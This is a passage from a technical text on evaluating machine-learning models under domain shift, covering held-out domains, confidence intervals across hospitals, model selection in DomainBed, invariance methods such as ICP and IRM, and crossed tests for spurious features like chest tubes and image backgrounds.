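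A low score in a held-out domain doesn't prove that the shift caused it, because the images there may be harder. Koh and colleagues give the example of a model that finds heads of wheat in photographs of fields. Where wheat grows more densely, the heads are harder to tell apart, and even a model trained on those fields would score poorly.

To separate the two explanations, the evaluator can keep the test images fixed and change the training data. Ideally, a second model would learn from an equally large training set from the test domain, but there are rarely enough labelled examples. WILDS usually replaces part of the training data with some of the examples from the test domain and tests on the others. For wheat, this raised the score from 49.6 to 63.3, so at least 13.7 points of the first model's shortfall came from the shift rather than from the difficulty of the fields. The true figure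 may be higher, because the second model still had to fit both domains.

Adding a little data from the new domain to the training set can greatly improve accuracy there. When Koh and colleagues moved one of the test hospital's ten slides into the training set, accuracy on the other nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%. That slide supplied about 5,000 small images, compared with 300,000 from the training hospitals. The results varied widely across ten runs, so the gain of 11.9 points has a margin of roughly ±8.

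For the wildlife cameras, the researchers compared one set of pictures from cameras seen in training with a different set from new cameras. They considered this acceptable because the cameras had been split at random, so neither set should be harder overall.

The result was the opposite for records of police stops in New York, where the task was to predict whether a person stopped on suspicion of carrying a weapon actually had one. Models did much worse for some places and racial groups than for others, but training specifically on the worst-off groups did not help. Koh and colleagues concluded that the data for these groups were noisier, possibly because of biased policing, so a method for handling domain shift could not have closed the gap.

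### Precision depends on the number of domains

The 15-point difference between two held-out hospitals in Camelyon17 shows how little one hospital can tell us about the next. With several, the evaluator can put a number on this uncertainty. Suppose a model reaches accuracies of 95, 93, 90, 84 and 70% at five held-out hospitals, with 2,000 test images from each. The mean is 86.4%. If the evaluator treats all 10,000 images as independent, the 95% interval is ±0.7 points. That interval is valid only for new images from the same five hospitals. For hospitals in general there are five observations, and the interval is

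mean ± t × s/√K

where K is the number of hospitals and s is the standard deviation of their accuracies. The multiplier t comes from Student's t distribution and exceeds the usual 1.96 because five values give only a rough estimate of s. Here s is 10.1 points and t is 2.78, so the interval is ±12.5 points, or from 73.9% to 98.9%.

More images per hospital would barely narrow the interval, because each hospital's accuracy already has a standard error of about one point or less. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the differences between hospitals. If those differences stayed the same, testing on 49 hospitals would narrow the interval to ±2.9 points, and narrowing it to ±2 points would take about 100 hospitals.

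A manager deciding whether to install the model at one more hospital needs a different interval, since a single hospital can be far from the mean. The formula for one new observation, t × s × √(1 + 1/K), gives ±30.6 points, so accuracy at the sixth hospital could plausibly be as low as 56%.

Both intervals assume that the five hospitals are a random sample of the hospitals that matter, and that accuracies are roughly normally distributed. The second assumption is doubtful when one hospital scores 70% and the rest score at least 84%. If the results come from rotation, they are also not fully independent, because any two of the five models share three of their four training hospitals. The intervals are approximate, but far more realistic than ±0.7.

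Even within one dataset, a model's score can depend on which people are in the test group. Hinduja, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Fold*, studied models that detect 12 facial muscle movements, such as a raised eyebrow. They divided the same people into three groups at random, trained on two groups and tested on the third, and repeated the division four times. The F1 score for a movement had a 95% margin of ±0.065 on average, while new methods in this field often report gains of 0.01 to 0.02. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the new methods, because the margin applies to one movement in one test group, while published scores average over all movements and groups. Hinduja and colleagues recommend holding out whole datasets, and they use five. This removes the variation caused by dividing people at random, but five datasets, like five hospitals, are a small sample of domains.

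### Choosing a model without seeing the test domain

Developers have to choose settings such as the learning rate, the strength of a penalty and the moment to stop training. They normally compare versions of the model on a validation set, which is labelled data that they use for neither training nor the final test. When the test domain is supposed to be new, it isn't obvious where the validation set should come from. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, argue that a training method without a rule for this is incomplete. Their software, DomainBed, offers three:

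- **Training-domain validation** sets aside part of every training domain and selects the version with the highest accuracy on these parts combined. It assumes that the test domain resembles the training domains.
- **Leave-one-domain-out validation** holds out each training domain in turn, selects the settings with the best average on the held-out domains, and retrains on all of them. It assumes that the training and test domains are draws from one population of domains.
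- **Test-domain validation** selects the version with the highest accuracy on labelled data from the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call this an oracle and do not consider it a valid way to compare methods. They limit it to 20 tries per method.

They then compared ordinary training (empirical risk minimisation, or ERM) with eight specialised methods on seven image datasets. For each method and held-out domain, they tried 20 random combinations of settings. They repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total. The table shows average accuracy, with separate columns for Coloured MNIST. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) favours features for which the same classifier is best in every domain.

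| Selection rule | ERM, all datasets | Best specialised method, all datasets | ERM, Coloured MNIST | IRM, Coloured MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain | 67.0% | 67.2% | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Leave-one-domain-out | 63.8% | 64.7% | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Test-domain (oracle) | 68.9% | 69.4% | 58.5% | 70.2% |

No specialised method beat ordinary training by more than one point on average, whichever model selection rule was used. Ordinary training also beat the best published results on four of the datasets. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute this to a larger network, varied training images and careful tuning, and add that the specialised methods might also improve with the same care.

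The Coloured MNIST columns show how much results can depend on model selection. IRM leads by 11.7 points if the developer may use the test domain to choose a model, but has no lead with training-domain validation. When the test domain is the one with reversed colours, validation data from the training domains favour networks that rely on colour. The same problem will arise wherever higher in-distribution accuracy goes with lower accuracy on other domains.

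Training-domain validation did better than leave-one-domain-out validation, but for ordinary training most of the 3.2-point difference came from Coloured MNIST. On the other six datasets, the difference averaged 0.8 points. In WILDS, Koh and colleagues found that validating on separate domains worked slightly better. Accuracy at Camelyon17's test hospital was 70.3% when they selected models using images from another new hospital and 65.8% when they used images from the training hospitals. At new wildlife cameras, the score was 31.0 with separate validation domains and 29.8 without them, and on four other datasets the two methods differed by less than one point. They suggest that separate validation domains may work better in WILDS because it has many more domains than DomainBed, and because DomainBed's domains can be as different as cartoons and photographs.

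### Ordinary training since DomainBed

Later comparisons have mostly supported the DomainBed result. Koh and colleagues tested three specialised methods on WILDS and found a large gain only for toxic comments, where giving more weight to the worst-off group raised its accuracy from 56.0% to 70.0%. Fomin tried seven remedies on malicious prompts, and none changed the result by more than two points. According to *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026), DomainBed led researchers to focus on the rigour of their evaluations.

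The baseline has also become stronger. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) describes ERM++, a version of ordinary training with better starting weights and optimisation, and notes that such details can change how methods rank. The comparisons of AI-text detectors had also needed a stronger baseline. Several specialised detectors had looked impressive next to an old classifier not trained on the benchmark's data, but when Shen and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on those data, it roughly matched or beat the specialised detectors.

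Some methods consistently improve on ordinary training, and they tend to work by averaging. *High-Rate Mixout* (2025) reports that combining the predictions or weights of several networks beats a single ordinarily trained network on DomainBed's datasets, although the comparison used 18 networks. SWAD, which averages one network's weights over the course of training, scored 72.9% on five datasets, compared with 69.6% for ordinary training. Neither approach requires the developer to specify which features are stable.

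A gain can also depend on how much of the network the developer trains. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) reports average gains of 2.1 to 4.2 points on three DomainBed datasets for a new method that trains on top of a frozen, pretrained network. When the researchers trained the whole network and tested it on photographs, the new method reached 95.0%, ordinary training 95.1% and IRM 95.2%. They attribute the tie to the test photographs being similar to ImageNet, which the network already handled well.

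### When pretraining has covered the test domain

That explanation raises a problem for any test with held-out domains, because a domain absent from the training data may still be familiar from pretraining. In *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) looked for signs of this in a network pretrained on ImageNet. In one version, they trained only the last layer, so the network had to rely on its ImageNet features. In another, they fine-tuned all the layers, which lets the training domains reshape those features. The table gives the results for PACS, whose four domains are styles of picture. Distance is measured between the image features in each domain and those in ImageNet.

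| Held-out domain | Distance from ImageNet | Last layer only | Whole network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 104 | 97.7% | 97.4% |
| Art | 128 | 71.8% | 86.1% |
| Cartoons | 149 | 53.8% | 80.4% |
| Sketches | 210 | 45.9% | 77.1% |

Fine-tuning on the other three styles raised accuracy by 31 points on sketches but not at all on photographs, so the high accuracy on photographs is little evidence of how well the network generalises from art, cartoons and sketches. Networks of different sizes and types showed the same pattern. The pattern disappeared on Office-Home, another set of picture styles, when Yu and colleagues used networks trained on ImageNet's images without its labels.

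They recommend this kind of pretraining for comparing methods, or no pretraining if the dataset is large enough. Their two new rankings of ten methods differ from the old one. RSC, a method related to dropout, rose from seventh place to second, and Fishr, which compares gradients between domains, fell from third to eighth in one new ranking and sixth in the other. SWAD stayed first. The new rankings also agreed better with a ranking based on networks without pretraining, with rank correlations of 0.58 and 0.60, compared with 0.26 for the old one. With only ten methods, though, a rank correlation below about 0.65 is not clearly distinguishable from zero.

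Whether test data that resemble the pretraining data count as a leak depends on the purpose of the test. They are a problem for a researcher comparing training methods, because pretraining obscures what each method contributes. A hospital needs to know only how accurate the finished model will be, whatever the source of that accuracy. But the test result is a good guide to this only if the hospital's own images are as well represented in the pretraining data as the test images are. A model that does well on held-out photographs because it was pretrained on millions of similar ones may still fail on scans from a rare type of machine.

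Unfamiliar domains are harder to find for models trained on web data. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) argues that CLIP has probably encountered most of the domains in existing benchmarks, so those benchmarks may overstate how well it handles new domains. After fine-tuning on ImageNet, CLIP did worse on datasets further from ImageNet. Outsiders often can't check which domains a chat model has seen, because its training data are secret.

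### Keeping some domains in reserve

A held-out domain stops being new once its results influence a decision about the model. If developers test 20 versions of a model at a held-out hospital and keep the best, they have used that hospital as a validation set, even though none of its images entered the training data. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026) lists such repeated use of test sets among the common problems in evaluation.

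With few domains, the effect can be large. Suppose 20 versions have the same average accuracy across all hospitals, but each version's accuracy varies from hospital to hospital with a standard deviation of 3 points. The best of the 20 at one hospital will score about 5.6 points above its true average, by luck alone. If developers instead choose by the average over five hospitals, the expected excess is 2.5 points, because good luck at one hospital partly cancels bad luck at another.

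Yu and colleagues measured this on real images. They defined leakage as the difference in test accuracy between models chosen by oracle selection and models chosen on the training domains. Using three test domains together instead of one reduced leakage by 35 to 79% in four experiments. Three of the four reductions were between 35 and 42%, close to the 42% expected from averaging independent luck across three domains. Leakage was small in absolute terms, at most 1.3 percentage points with a single test domain.

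Information can also leak without anyone selecting on the test domain directly. Yu and colleagues note that researchers may narrow the settings they search because of earlier results on the same public benchmark. Even a validation rule that doesn't use the test domains then chooses among settings that those domains helped to select. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz mention one safeguard, adding random noise to each accuracy before reporting it. This limits overfitting to particular test images, but the results still come from the same few domains.

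The more reliable remedy is to divide the held-out domains into several sets and test on them one at a time. With 20 hospitals, for example, developers could train on ten, validate on four, and reserve two sets of three for testing. They would test the finished model on the first set. If the result leads them to change the model, those three hospitals become validation data, and the developers test the changed model on the second set.

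This leaves less data for training, and each reserve set gives only a rough estimate. With three hospitals, the multiplier t is 4.3, so a standard deviation of 10 points between hospitals would produce an interval of ±25 points around their mean. Such a test can reveal a serious failure but can't show which of two good models is better. A company that keeps adding hospitals can replenish the reserve by testing the current model at each new site before using any of that site's data for training.

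## Stable features and invariance across domains

In the example with five held-out hospitals, accuracy at a sixth could plausibly have been as low as 56%. Testing at more hospitals would narrow the range of plausible accuracies, but slowly. Another approach is to find out which features the model relies on. If it uses only stable features, its errors at the sixth hospital should follow the same pattern as at the other five.

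### The invariance condition

Let S be a set of features, and let P^e(Y | S) be the distribution of the label given those features in domain e. The set is stable, or invariant, over a list of domains if

P^e(Y | S) = P^e′(Y | S) for all domains e and e′ on the list

A model that uses only S can still have different error rates in different domains. Suppose an X-ray model is right about 95% of clear images and 60% of unclear ones in every hospital. Its accuracy is 91.5% where 90% of images are clear, and 77.5% where 50% are. The evaluator can predict its accuracy at a new hospital from just the fraction of images that are unclear, which can be measured without knowing the diagnoses.

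The usual reason to expect stable features is causal. *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (Machlanski, Riley and colleagues, 2025) describes the world as a set of separate mechanisms, where changing one leaves the others as they were. If a fixed mechanism produces the label from its direct causes, then P(Y | causes) stays the same however much the causes or the label's consequences change. *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) explains that the causal model has the lowest possible worst-case error if the features include every direct cause of the label and the new domain differs only through interventions on the features. Under mild interventions, other models can have much lower errors.

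Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, illustrate this with two causes of a disease, X₁ and X₂, and two symptoms, X₃ and X₄:

Y = X₁ + X₂ + noise, X₃ = Y + noise, X₄ = Y + noise

The causes and the noise terms all have variance 1. In the new domain, something raises X₁, X₂ and X₃ by an extra t each, while X₄ depends on Y as before. The table shows the mean squared error in the new domain for models trained on the old one. The last row follows from the same equations.

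| Features in the model | Error | t = 0 | t = 1 | t = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both causes | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Both causes and X₄ | 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| All four features | 1/3 + t²/9 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 1.33 |
| X₁ only | 2 + t² | 2.00 | 3.00 | 11.00 |

Adding X₄ halves the error of the causal model without making it unstable, so a symptom can be as stable as a cause. X₁ is a cause but is unstable on its own, because a model that uses only X₁ can't account for changes in X₂. Using all four features gives the lowest error until t reaches about 1.2.

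### Invariant causal prediction

Invariant causal prediction (ICP), which Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen introduced in 2016, turns the condition into a statistical test:

1. Choose a set of features S and fit one regression of Y on S to the data from all domains.
2. Calculate the residuals, which are the differences between the actual and predicted values of Y.
3. Test whether the residuals have the same distribution in every domain, and keep S if the test does not reject this.
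4. Repeat for every possible set, and report the features that belong to all the sets kept.

Keeping only the features that appear in every set that passes the test helps prevent false discoveries. If the true causes are stable, the set containing exactly those causes will probably pass. In that case, any feature shared by all the passing sets must be a true cause.

The number of possible feature sets doubles with each additional feature and passes one million at 20 features. Arjovsky and colleagues add that invariant causal prediction (ICP) requires variables with a causal meaning, which individual pixels lack.

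ICP can identify a cause correctly and still produce a bad model. Suppose that Kostin and colleagues' two training domains differ only in the average of X₁. All eight feature sets that contain X₁ are then stable across them, and X₁ is the only feature they share. A model that uses only X₁ has an error of 2 + t² in the new domain. Two of the eight sets are also stable there, but the training data are not enough to identify which two.

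ICP often identifies no causes. It returned at least one cause in only one of the six tasks for which Nastl and Hardt report results. When Kostin and colleagues tried it on gene-expression data, it accepted no set of predictors, which they attributed to the many unobserved variables in that system.

### Invariant risk minimisation

Arjovsky and colleagues designed invariant risk minimisation (IRM) for inputs such as images, where the useful features must first be learned. A network Φ turns the input into features, and a classifier w turns the features into a prediction. With R_e for the risk in domain e, IRM chooses Φ and w to

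minimise Σ R_e(w∘Φ), subject to: w minimises R_e(w∘Φ) in every training domain e

The same classifier must therefore be the best for these features in every domain. For squared error and the usual classification loss, this means the average label given the features is equal across domains. This is weaker than ICP's requirement that the whole distribution of the residuals be equal across domains.

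The difference between ICP and IRM matters when some domains are noisier than others. In an example from Arjovsky and colleagues, Y is X₁ plus noise, and X₂ is Y plus noise. X₁ and the noise added to it both have variance 10 in one domain and 20 in the other, while the noise added to Y always has variance 1. The best prediction from X₁ alone is X₁ itself in both domains, so X₁ meets IRM's condition. ICP rejects X₁ because the residual variance changes from 10 to 20. IRM rejects using both features because the best weights on X₁ and X₂ are 0.09 and 0.91 in the first domain but 0.05 and 0.95 in the second.

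The exact objective is hard to solve because checking the constraint is itself an optimisation problem. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore proposed a practical version, IRMv1, which minimises

Σ [R_e(f) + λ × (slope of R_e(w·f) at w = 1)²]

Here w is a number that multiplies the model's output. The penalty is zero when scaling the output slightly up or down would not improve the loss in any domain.

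Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, showed that this is a much weaker condition. They reduced Coloured MNIST to its two features, shape and colour, and let shape match the label 90% of the time. Colour matched it 80% and 75% of the time in the two training domains and 10% in the new one. The table gives half the mean squared error, with the labels coded as −1 and +1:

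| Model | Colour at 80% | Colour at 75% | Colour at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Exact IRM (shape only) | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Best model with zero IRMv1 penalty | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

In the new domain, the model that satisfies the IRMv1 condition does worse than a model trained the ordinary way. More training domains would not help, because the condition is a linear equation in colour's rate of agreement, so a model that satisfies it at two rates satisfies it at every rate.

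All three models predict the class that shape indicates, so each is 90% accurate in every domain. They differ only in their confidence, which comparing accuracies cannot detect.

### Checking a finished model

An evaluator usually has a finished model f and no list of the features it uses. The invariance condition still applies if the model's output takes the place of S, so that P^e(Y | f(X)) should be the same in every domain. There are three common ways to compare domains:

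- **Risk** should be the same in every domain. Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022), in *Modeling the Data-Generating Process Is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, use the term "risk-invariant" for a model that meets this condition.
- **Calibration** is the match between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies. The evaluator takes the cases with the same output and compares how often each label occurs among them.
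- **Residuals** serve the same purpose for numerical predictions. Both their average and their spread should be the same.

The IRMv1 model is poorly calibrated, especially in the new domain. When shape and colour conflict, its output corresponds to a 65% probability that shape is right. Shape is actually right 69% and 75% of the time in the two training domains, and 99% of the time in the new one.

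A model that predicts from colour in the original Coloured MNIST fails too, because it is right 90% of the time in one training domain and 80% in the other. With 200 labelled test images per domain, a standard test at the 5% level has about an 80% chance of detecting this ten-point difference. With 50 images per domain, the chance falls to about 30%, so the colour model would usually pass.

A pass can mean that the feature is stable or that the sample is too small to detect instability. Reporting an interval for the difference between domains helps distinguish the two. With 200 images per domain, the interval for the shape model is about ±8.5 points, which is wide enough to allow considerable instability. With 10,000 per domain, it is ±1.2 points.

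If colour matched the label 85% of the time in both training domains, it would satisfy the invariance condition exactly, and nothing in the data would show the evaluator that the association could reverse. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* proves more generally that when the misleading features do not vary between domains, it can be impossible to identify the stable ones even with unlimited data. A few diverse domains can therefore be more informative than many similar ones. In one of the paper's settings, the amount of data required is inversely proportional to the square of the variation between domains. Roughly the same relationship holds for the colour test, which needs about 700 images per domain to detect a difference of five points.

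The paper also proposes a simple measure of diversity. For each feature, the evaluator calculates the correlation with the label in every domain and takes the range across domains. The measure is the median of these ranges. It can be close to zero even when the correlation of one important feature varies widely, so the evaluator should also look at the largest ranges.

### When equal risk misleads

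A model can have the same risk in two domains but make different errors in each. Suppose half the patients at each of two hospitals are ill. At the first, the model misses 40% of the ill patients and raises no false alarms. At the second, it finds every ill patient but flags 40% of the healthy ones. Its accuracy is 80% at both. Calibration shows the difference, because a flagged patient is certainly ill at the first hospital but has only a 71% chance of being ill at the second.

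Unequal risk can be just as misleading. In the example with noise variances of 10 and 20, the stable model based on X₁ has mean squared errors of 10 and 20. Ordinary training on the pooled data produces a model that puts nearly all its weight on X₂ and has errors of 0.92 and 0.96. An evaluator comparing risks would choose the second model, but its error would rise to about 74 if X₂ followed −Y instead of Y in the first domain. The evaluator would learn more here by fitting a regression in each domain and comparing the weights.

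The right comparison also depends on the kind of shift. Kaur and colleagues sort many training methods by the condition each method enforces. Some require the features to have the same distribution in every domain, some require this only among cases with the same label, and others, including IRM, require the label to have the same distribution given the features. Kaur and colleagues prove that no single condition of this kind is right for all shifts.

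A flu outbreak raises the share of people with a cough and the chance that someone with a cough has flu, but it doesn't change how common coughing is among people with flu or among people without it. If an evaluator expects only the frequency of flu to differ between domains, the useful check is whether the model detects the same share of flu cases in each domain and correctly rules out flu in the same share of people without it.

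Kaur and colleagues also tested digits in which both colour and rotation shifted. Ordinary training reached 25.2% accuracy and IRM reached 39.6%. A method that chose its conditions according to how each attribute was related to the label reached 54.1%, but using it requires knowing those relations, which often cannot be determined from the data.

### Three levels of stable prediction

Choosing features is only one way to make a prediction stable. *A Universal Hierarchy of Shift-Stable Distributions* (Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria, 2019) starts from a graph with an arrow from each cause to its effect and marks the arrows that may change between domains. A prediction is stable if the mechanism behind the label does not change and no statistical connection between the features and the label runs through a marked arrow.

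In one example, a model learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die. The hospital had been sending these patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment protected them. The association would be dangerous in a model that decides whom to admit. If the records showed who had gone to intensive care, adding that feature would make the prediction stable when admission policy changes.

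Subbaswamy and colleagues distinguish three levels of stable prediction:

1. **Conditional distributions**, P(Y | Z), use some of the features as they are. ICP works at this level. It can be wasteful, as in an X-ray example where each hospital department has its own style of image. The only stable prediction at this level ignores the image and gives every patient the average risk of pneumonia.
2. **Interventional distributions**, P(Y | Z, do(W)), describe what would happen if someone set the variables W by hand. This removes every arrow into W. In the X-ray example, it cuts the link between department and style, and the image becomes usable again.
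3. **Counterfactual distributions** can remove a single arrow. In a linear model, this means subtracting one variable's effect from another, as in Z* = Z − λX, and using Z* for the prediction.

Each level includes the ones before it, so a stable prediction may exist even if no set of features passes ICP's test. But the second and third levels require knowing the graph, and ordinary data are not always enough to estimate them. The third also requires assumptions about the form of the equations.

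### What stability costs on average

Subbaswamy and colleagues used 17,379 hourly records of bike rentals to measure how much predictive performance a model loses when it uses only stable features. They trained on each season in turn and tested on the other three. They compared a model that used all the weather features with one that used only humidity and wind speed, which a selection method had identified as stable.

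| | All features | Stable features |
|---|---|---|
| Median error, training season | 37 | 41 |
| Average error, other seasons | 51 | 58 |
| Range of errors, other seasons | 105 | 35 |

The stable model was more consistent but worse on average, even in new seasons. The selection method had also used data from all four seasons, an advantage it would not have in a real application.

In one simulation, the strength of an unstable relation was 5 in training and varied around that value in new domains. A model that used the relation had lower average error than one that didn't, as long as the standard deviation was below about 3. Its worst-case error was higher however much the relation varied. Whether a failed stability check should count against a model therefore depends on whether the evaluator cares about average or worst-case error and, for average error, on how much they expect the relation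 to vary.

### Invariances that end

Testing a relation across known domains can't show that it will hold in a new one. Kostin and colleagues note that no amount of data from the training domains can establish this without knowledge of the causes and the shift. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz likewise note that any training method for unseen domains has to assume that something stays the same.

Causal relations can also vary across domains. Nastl and Hardt cite research on class sizes, in which smaller classes improved results in California much less than in Tennessee. The effect of class size presumably depends on other conditions, such as the supply of good teachers, and a model that omits them would not be stable.

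A failed invariance check is stronger evidence than a passed one, because two domains are enough to prove that a relation varies. However, the size of the difference between domains is a poor guide to the size of later losses. In Coloured MNIST, a ten-point difference preceded a fall of up to 80 points.

Stability is neither sufficient nor necessary for low error. A stable feature can be useless for prediction, and in Kostin and colleagues' example, the model that uses all four features is unstable but has the lowest error when the shift is small.

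### Causal features against all features

Nastl and Hardt tested whether causal features transfer better in practice. They used 16 prediction tasks on tabular data about health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, each with at least one new domain for testing. For every task, they used existing research to select a set of features that almost certainly influence the outcome and a broader set that arguably do. In the diabetes task, education and past smoking counted as causal. Obesity counted as only arguably causal, because treatment for diabetes can also affect weight. High blood pressure was in neither set, since diabetes contributes to it.

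They trained about 42,000 models. In all 16 tasks, the models with all features had the highest accuracy in both the old and the new domains, within the margin of error. In seven tasks, they also lost significantly less accuracy between domains than the models with causal features. Adding consequences of the outcome, such as high blood pressure, improved accuracy in new domains in all five tasks that had such features. IRM and related methods never beat standard models trained on the arguably causal features.

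These results are strong evidence against choosing a short list of causes and expecting it to transfer. They are less informative about stability in general. In seven tasks, the models with causal features mostly predicted the most common answer, so the features contained too little information for a useful comparison. The broader sets sometimes included nearly every feature, such as 39 of 40 for predicting sepsis. In 15 of the 16 tasks, the loss of accuracy between domains for models using these broader sets was indistinguishable from that for models using all features.

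Machlanski and colleagues replied that the causal features were often not stable. In three of the tasks with the largest gaps, they found that many features in the causal sets, such as race and place of birth in the income task, were among those whose relation to the outcome changed most. For many of the other features, that relation hardly changed. In a simulation where the non-causal features reversed their effect, the causal model did better, as expected.

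This explains the results but doesn't justify the original advice. If experts who consult the literature select unstable features, calling a feature causal can't replace measuring its stability. That measurement requires labels from several domains, so a developer with only one domain can't make it.

In *When Shift Happens*, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) argue that hidden common causes make the relation between features and outcome differ across domains. For example, a state's economic policy may affect both household income and who receives food stamps. If policy differs between states and the data do not record it, the relation between income and food stamps differs too. Other features can then improve predictions by indicating what the policy is, even if they have no influence on the outcome. In a simulation with a known hidden cause, adding such features reduced the error.

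Their evidence that this happens in real data is weaker. They infer hidden causes from the presence of every type of shift in eight datasets, but their estimates are inconsistent. Covariate shift plus concept shift must equal label shift plus the shift in features given the label, because both sums measure the total shift. For hospital readmissions, the first sum is 2.13 and the second is 0.18.

Their accuracy figures for new domains are still useful, because they average over several settings of each method rather than taking the best:

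| Method | Causal | Arguably causal | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Neural network | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
| Group DRO (focuses on the worst group) | 69.6% | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| IRM | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |
| VREx | 56.6% | 63.5% | 63.1% |

The short list of causal features performs worst with every method. The broader set performs slightly better than using all features with three methods and slightly worse with two, so leaving out the clearly non-causal features makes little difference.

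Nastl and Hardt suggest a simpler explanation for why models that use all features do well. If domains differ only in how common each kind of case is, and the best prediction for each kind stays the same, then the best model in one domain is also the best in the others. In their simulations, causal features had the highest accuracy only after a strong shift. They suggest that causal methods might help in the pneumonia example, since deciding whom to admit is very different from predicting deaths among patients already in hospital.

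A few labelled cases from the new domain can help choose between a stable model and one that uses all features. Kostin and colleagues prove that the number required is roughly proportional to 1/Δ, where Δ is the difference between the two models' errors, and that no method can succeed with substantially fewer. In their example, Δ is 0.83 for a larger shift (t = 3) and 0.02 for a smaller one (t = 1.3), so the smaller shift requires about 40 times as many cases. In simulations, four cases were enough for large shifts but not for medium ones, where eight gave much better results. When the errors are so close that telling the models apart would take many cases, choosing the wrong one adds little error.

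## Tests that break unstable associations

A stability check can compare only domains with labelled data, and an unstable feature may look stable in all of them. An evaluator who suspects that a model relies on a certain feature, such as colour in Coloured MNIST, can test this more directly by building test data in which the feature's usual association with the label does not hold.

### Crossing a feature with the label

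Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model trained to recognise collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. Many of the X-rays with a collapsed lung also showed a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat the condition after diagnosing it. A model that relies on the tube will do well on these images but miss patients who have not yet been diagnosed.

To test for this, the evaluator records whether each X-ray shows a tube and crosses that with the diagnosis, which gives four groups. Suppose a test set of 1,000 X-rays produces these results:

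| Group | X-rays | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, tube | 160 | 95% |
| Collapsed lung, no tube | 40 | 30% |
| No collapsed lung, tube | 40 | 45% |
| No collapsed lung, no tube | 760 | 98% |

Overall accuracy is 92.7%, barely above the 92% that a rule based only on tubes would score. As with the surgical ink, the failure shows only when the results are split by both feature and diagnosis. The model detects fewer than a third of the collapsed lungs without a tube. On a test set with equal numbers in each group, it would score 67%.

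Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy over a set of defined groups, here 30%. It usually comes from the group with the fewest examples, so the estimate is imprecise. With 40 X-rays in that group, the 95% interval runs from about 16% to 44%. Narrowing it to ±3 points would take about 900 X-rays from the group. Because the group makes up 4% of the total, a random sample would need 22,500 X-rays to supply them. Evaluators therefore have to seek out the rare combinations.

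The measure also changes which methods look good. Salaudeen and Koyejo (2022), in *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations*, present a training method that was only about as accurate as existing ones on average across domains, but more accurate in the worst domain.

### Dogs on the wrong background

Image researchers often build these tests by combining each type of object with each type of background. Waterbirds, one of the most widely used, consists of land birds and water birds pasted onto pictures of land and water. It no longer separates methods well. *Spawrious* (Lynch, Dovonon et al., 2023) reports that Group DRO, which gives more weight to the worst-performing group during training, reaches 90.5% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. The paper also cites a finding that simply balancing the classes removes most of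 the difficulty.

Lynch and colleagues built a harder test from 152,064 artificial photographs of four dog breeds in six kinds of place. An image generator made each picture from a description that combined a breed and a place with a random fur colour, pose and time of day. In the "one-to-one" version of the test, each breed has a main background in training and a different one in the test. These are the pairings at the hardest level:

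| Breed | Main training background | Test background |
|---|---|---|
| Bulldog | Jungle | Mountain |
| Dachshund | Mountain | Snow |
| Labrador | Snow | Desert |
| Corgi | Desert | Jungle |

In the test pictures, each breed appears against a background that was the main training background for another breed, so a model that relied only on background would get every picture wrong, while random guessing would get a quarter right. The main background appears in 97% of each breed's pictures in one training domain and 87% in the other, and the remaining pictures show a beach. This difference could allow methods that compare domains to detect that the link between breed and background is unstable.

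In the "many-to-many" version, two breeds share two backgrounds, the other two breeds share two more, and the test swaps the backgrounds between the pairs. The table shows accuracy for ResNet18, a small network pretrained on ImageNet. CORAL and MMD-AAE make the features of different training domains statistically similar.

| Method | One-to-one, hardest | Many-to-many, hardest | Average of all six levels |
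|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 65.7% | 47.0% | 63.1% |
| IRM | 63.8% | 44.5% | 60.6% |
| Group DRO | 60.9% | 52.8% | 63.5% |
| CORAL | 72.2% | 56.5% | 70.8% |
| MMD-AAE | 72.6% | 58.3% | 71.9% |

Ordinary training scored well above zero, so the network had learned a good deal about the dogs as well as the places. IRM did worse than ordinary training, although the training domains differed in just the way that IRM needs, while CORAL, which had failed on Coloured MNIST, gained almost eight points. A method's success at breaking one association therefore seems to be a poor guide to its success at breaking another. Similarly, in a comparison of published worst-group accuracies, the best method on Waterbirds came second to last on NICO++, another collection of objects in different surroundings.

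Lynch and colleagues set the difficulty levels by trying out combinations of breeds and backgrounds on a classifier trained in the ordinary way, and they have no theory of why some combinations are harder. The scores are useful for comparing models on the same pictures, but their absolute values don't estimate how often a dog classifier will fail in real use.

### Editing one input at a time

A crossed test compares different cases, which may differ in more than the suspected feature. For example, patients with a collapsed lung but no tube may have a smaller collapse, which is harder to detect even for a model that ignores tubes. Contrastive tests avoid this problem by editing a single case.

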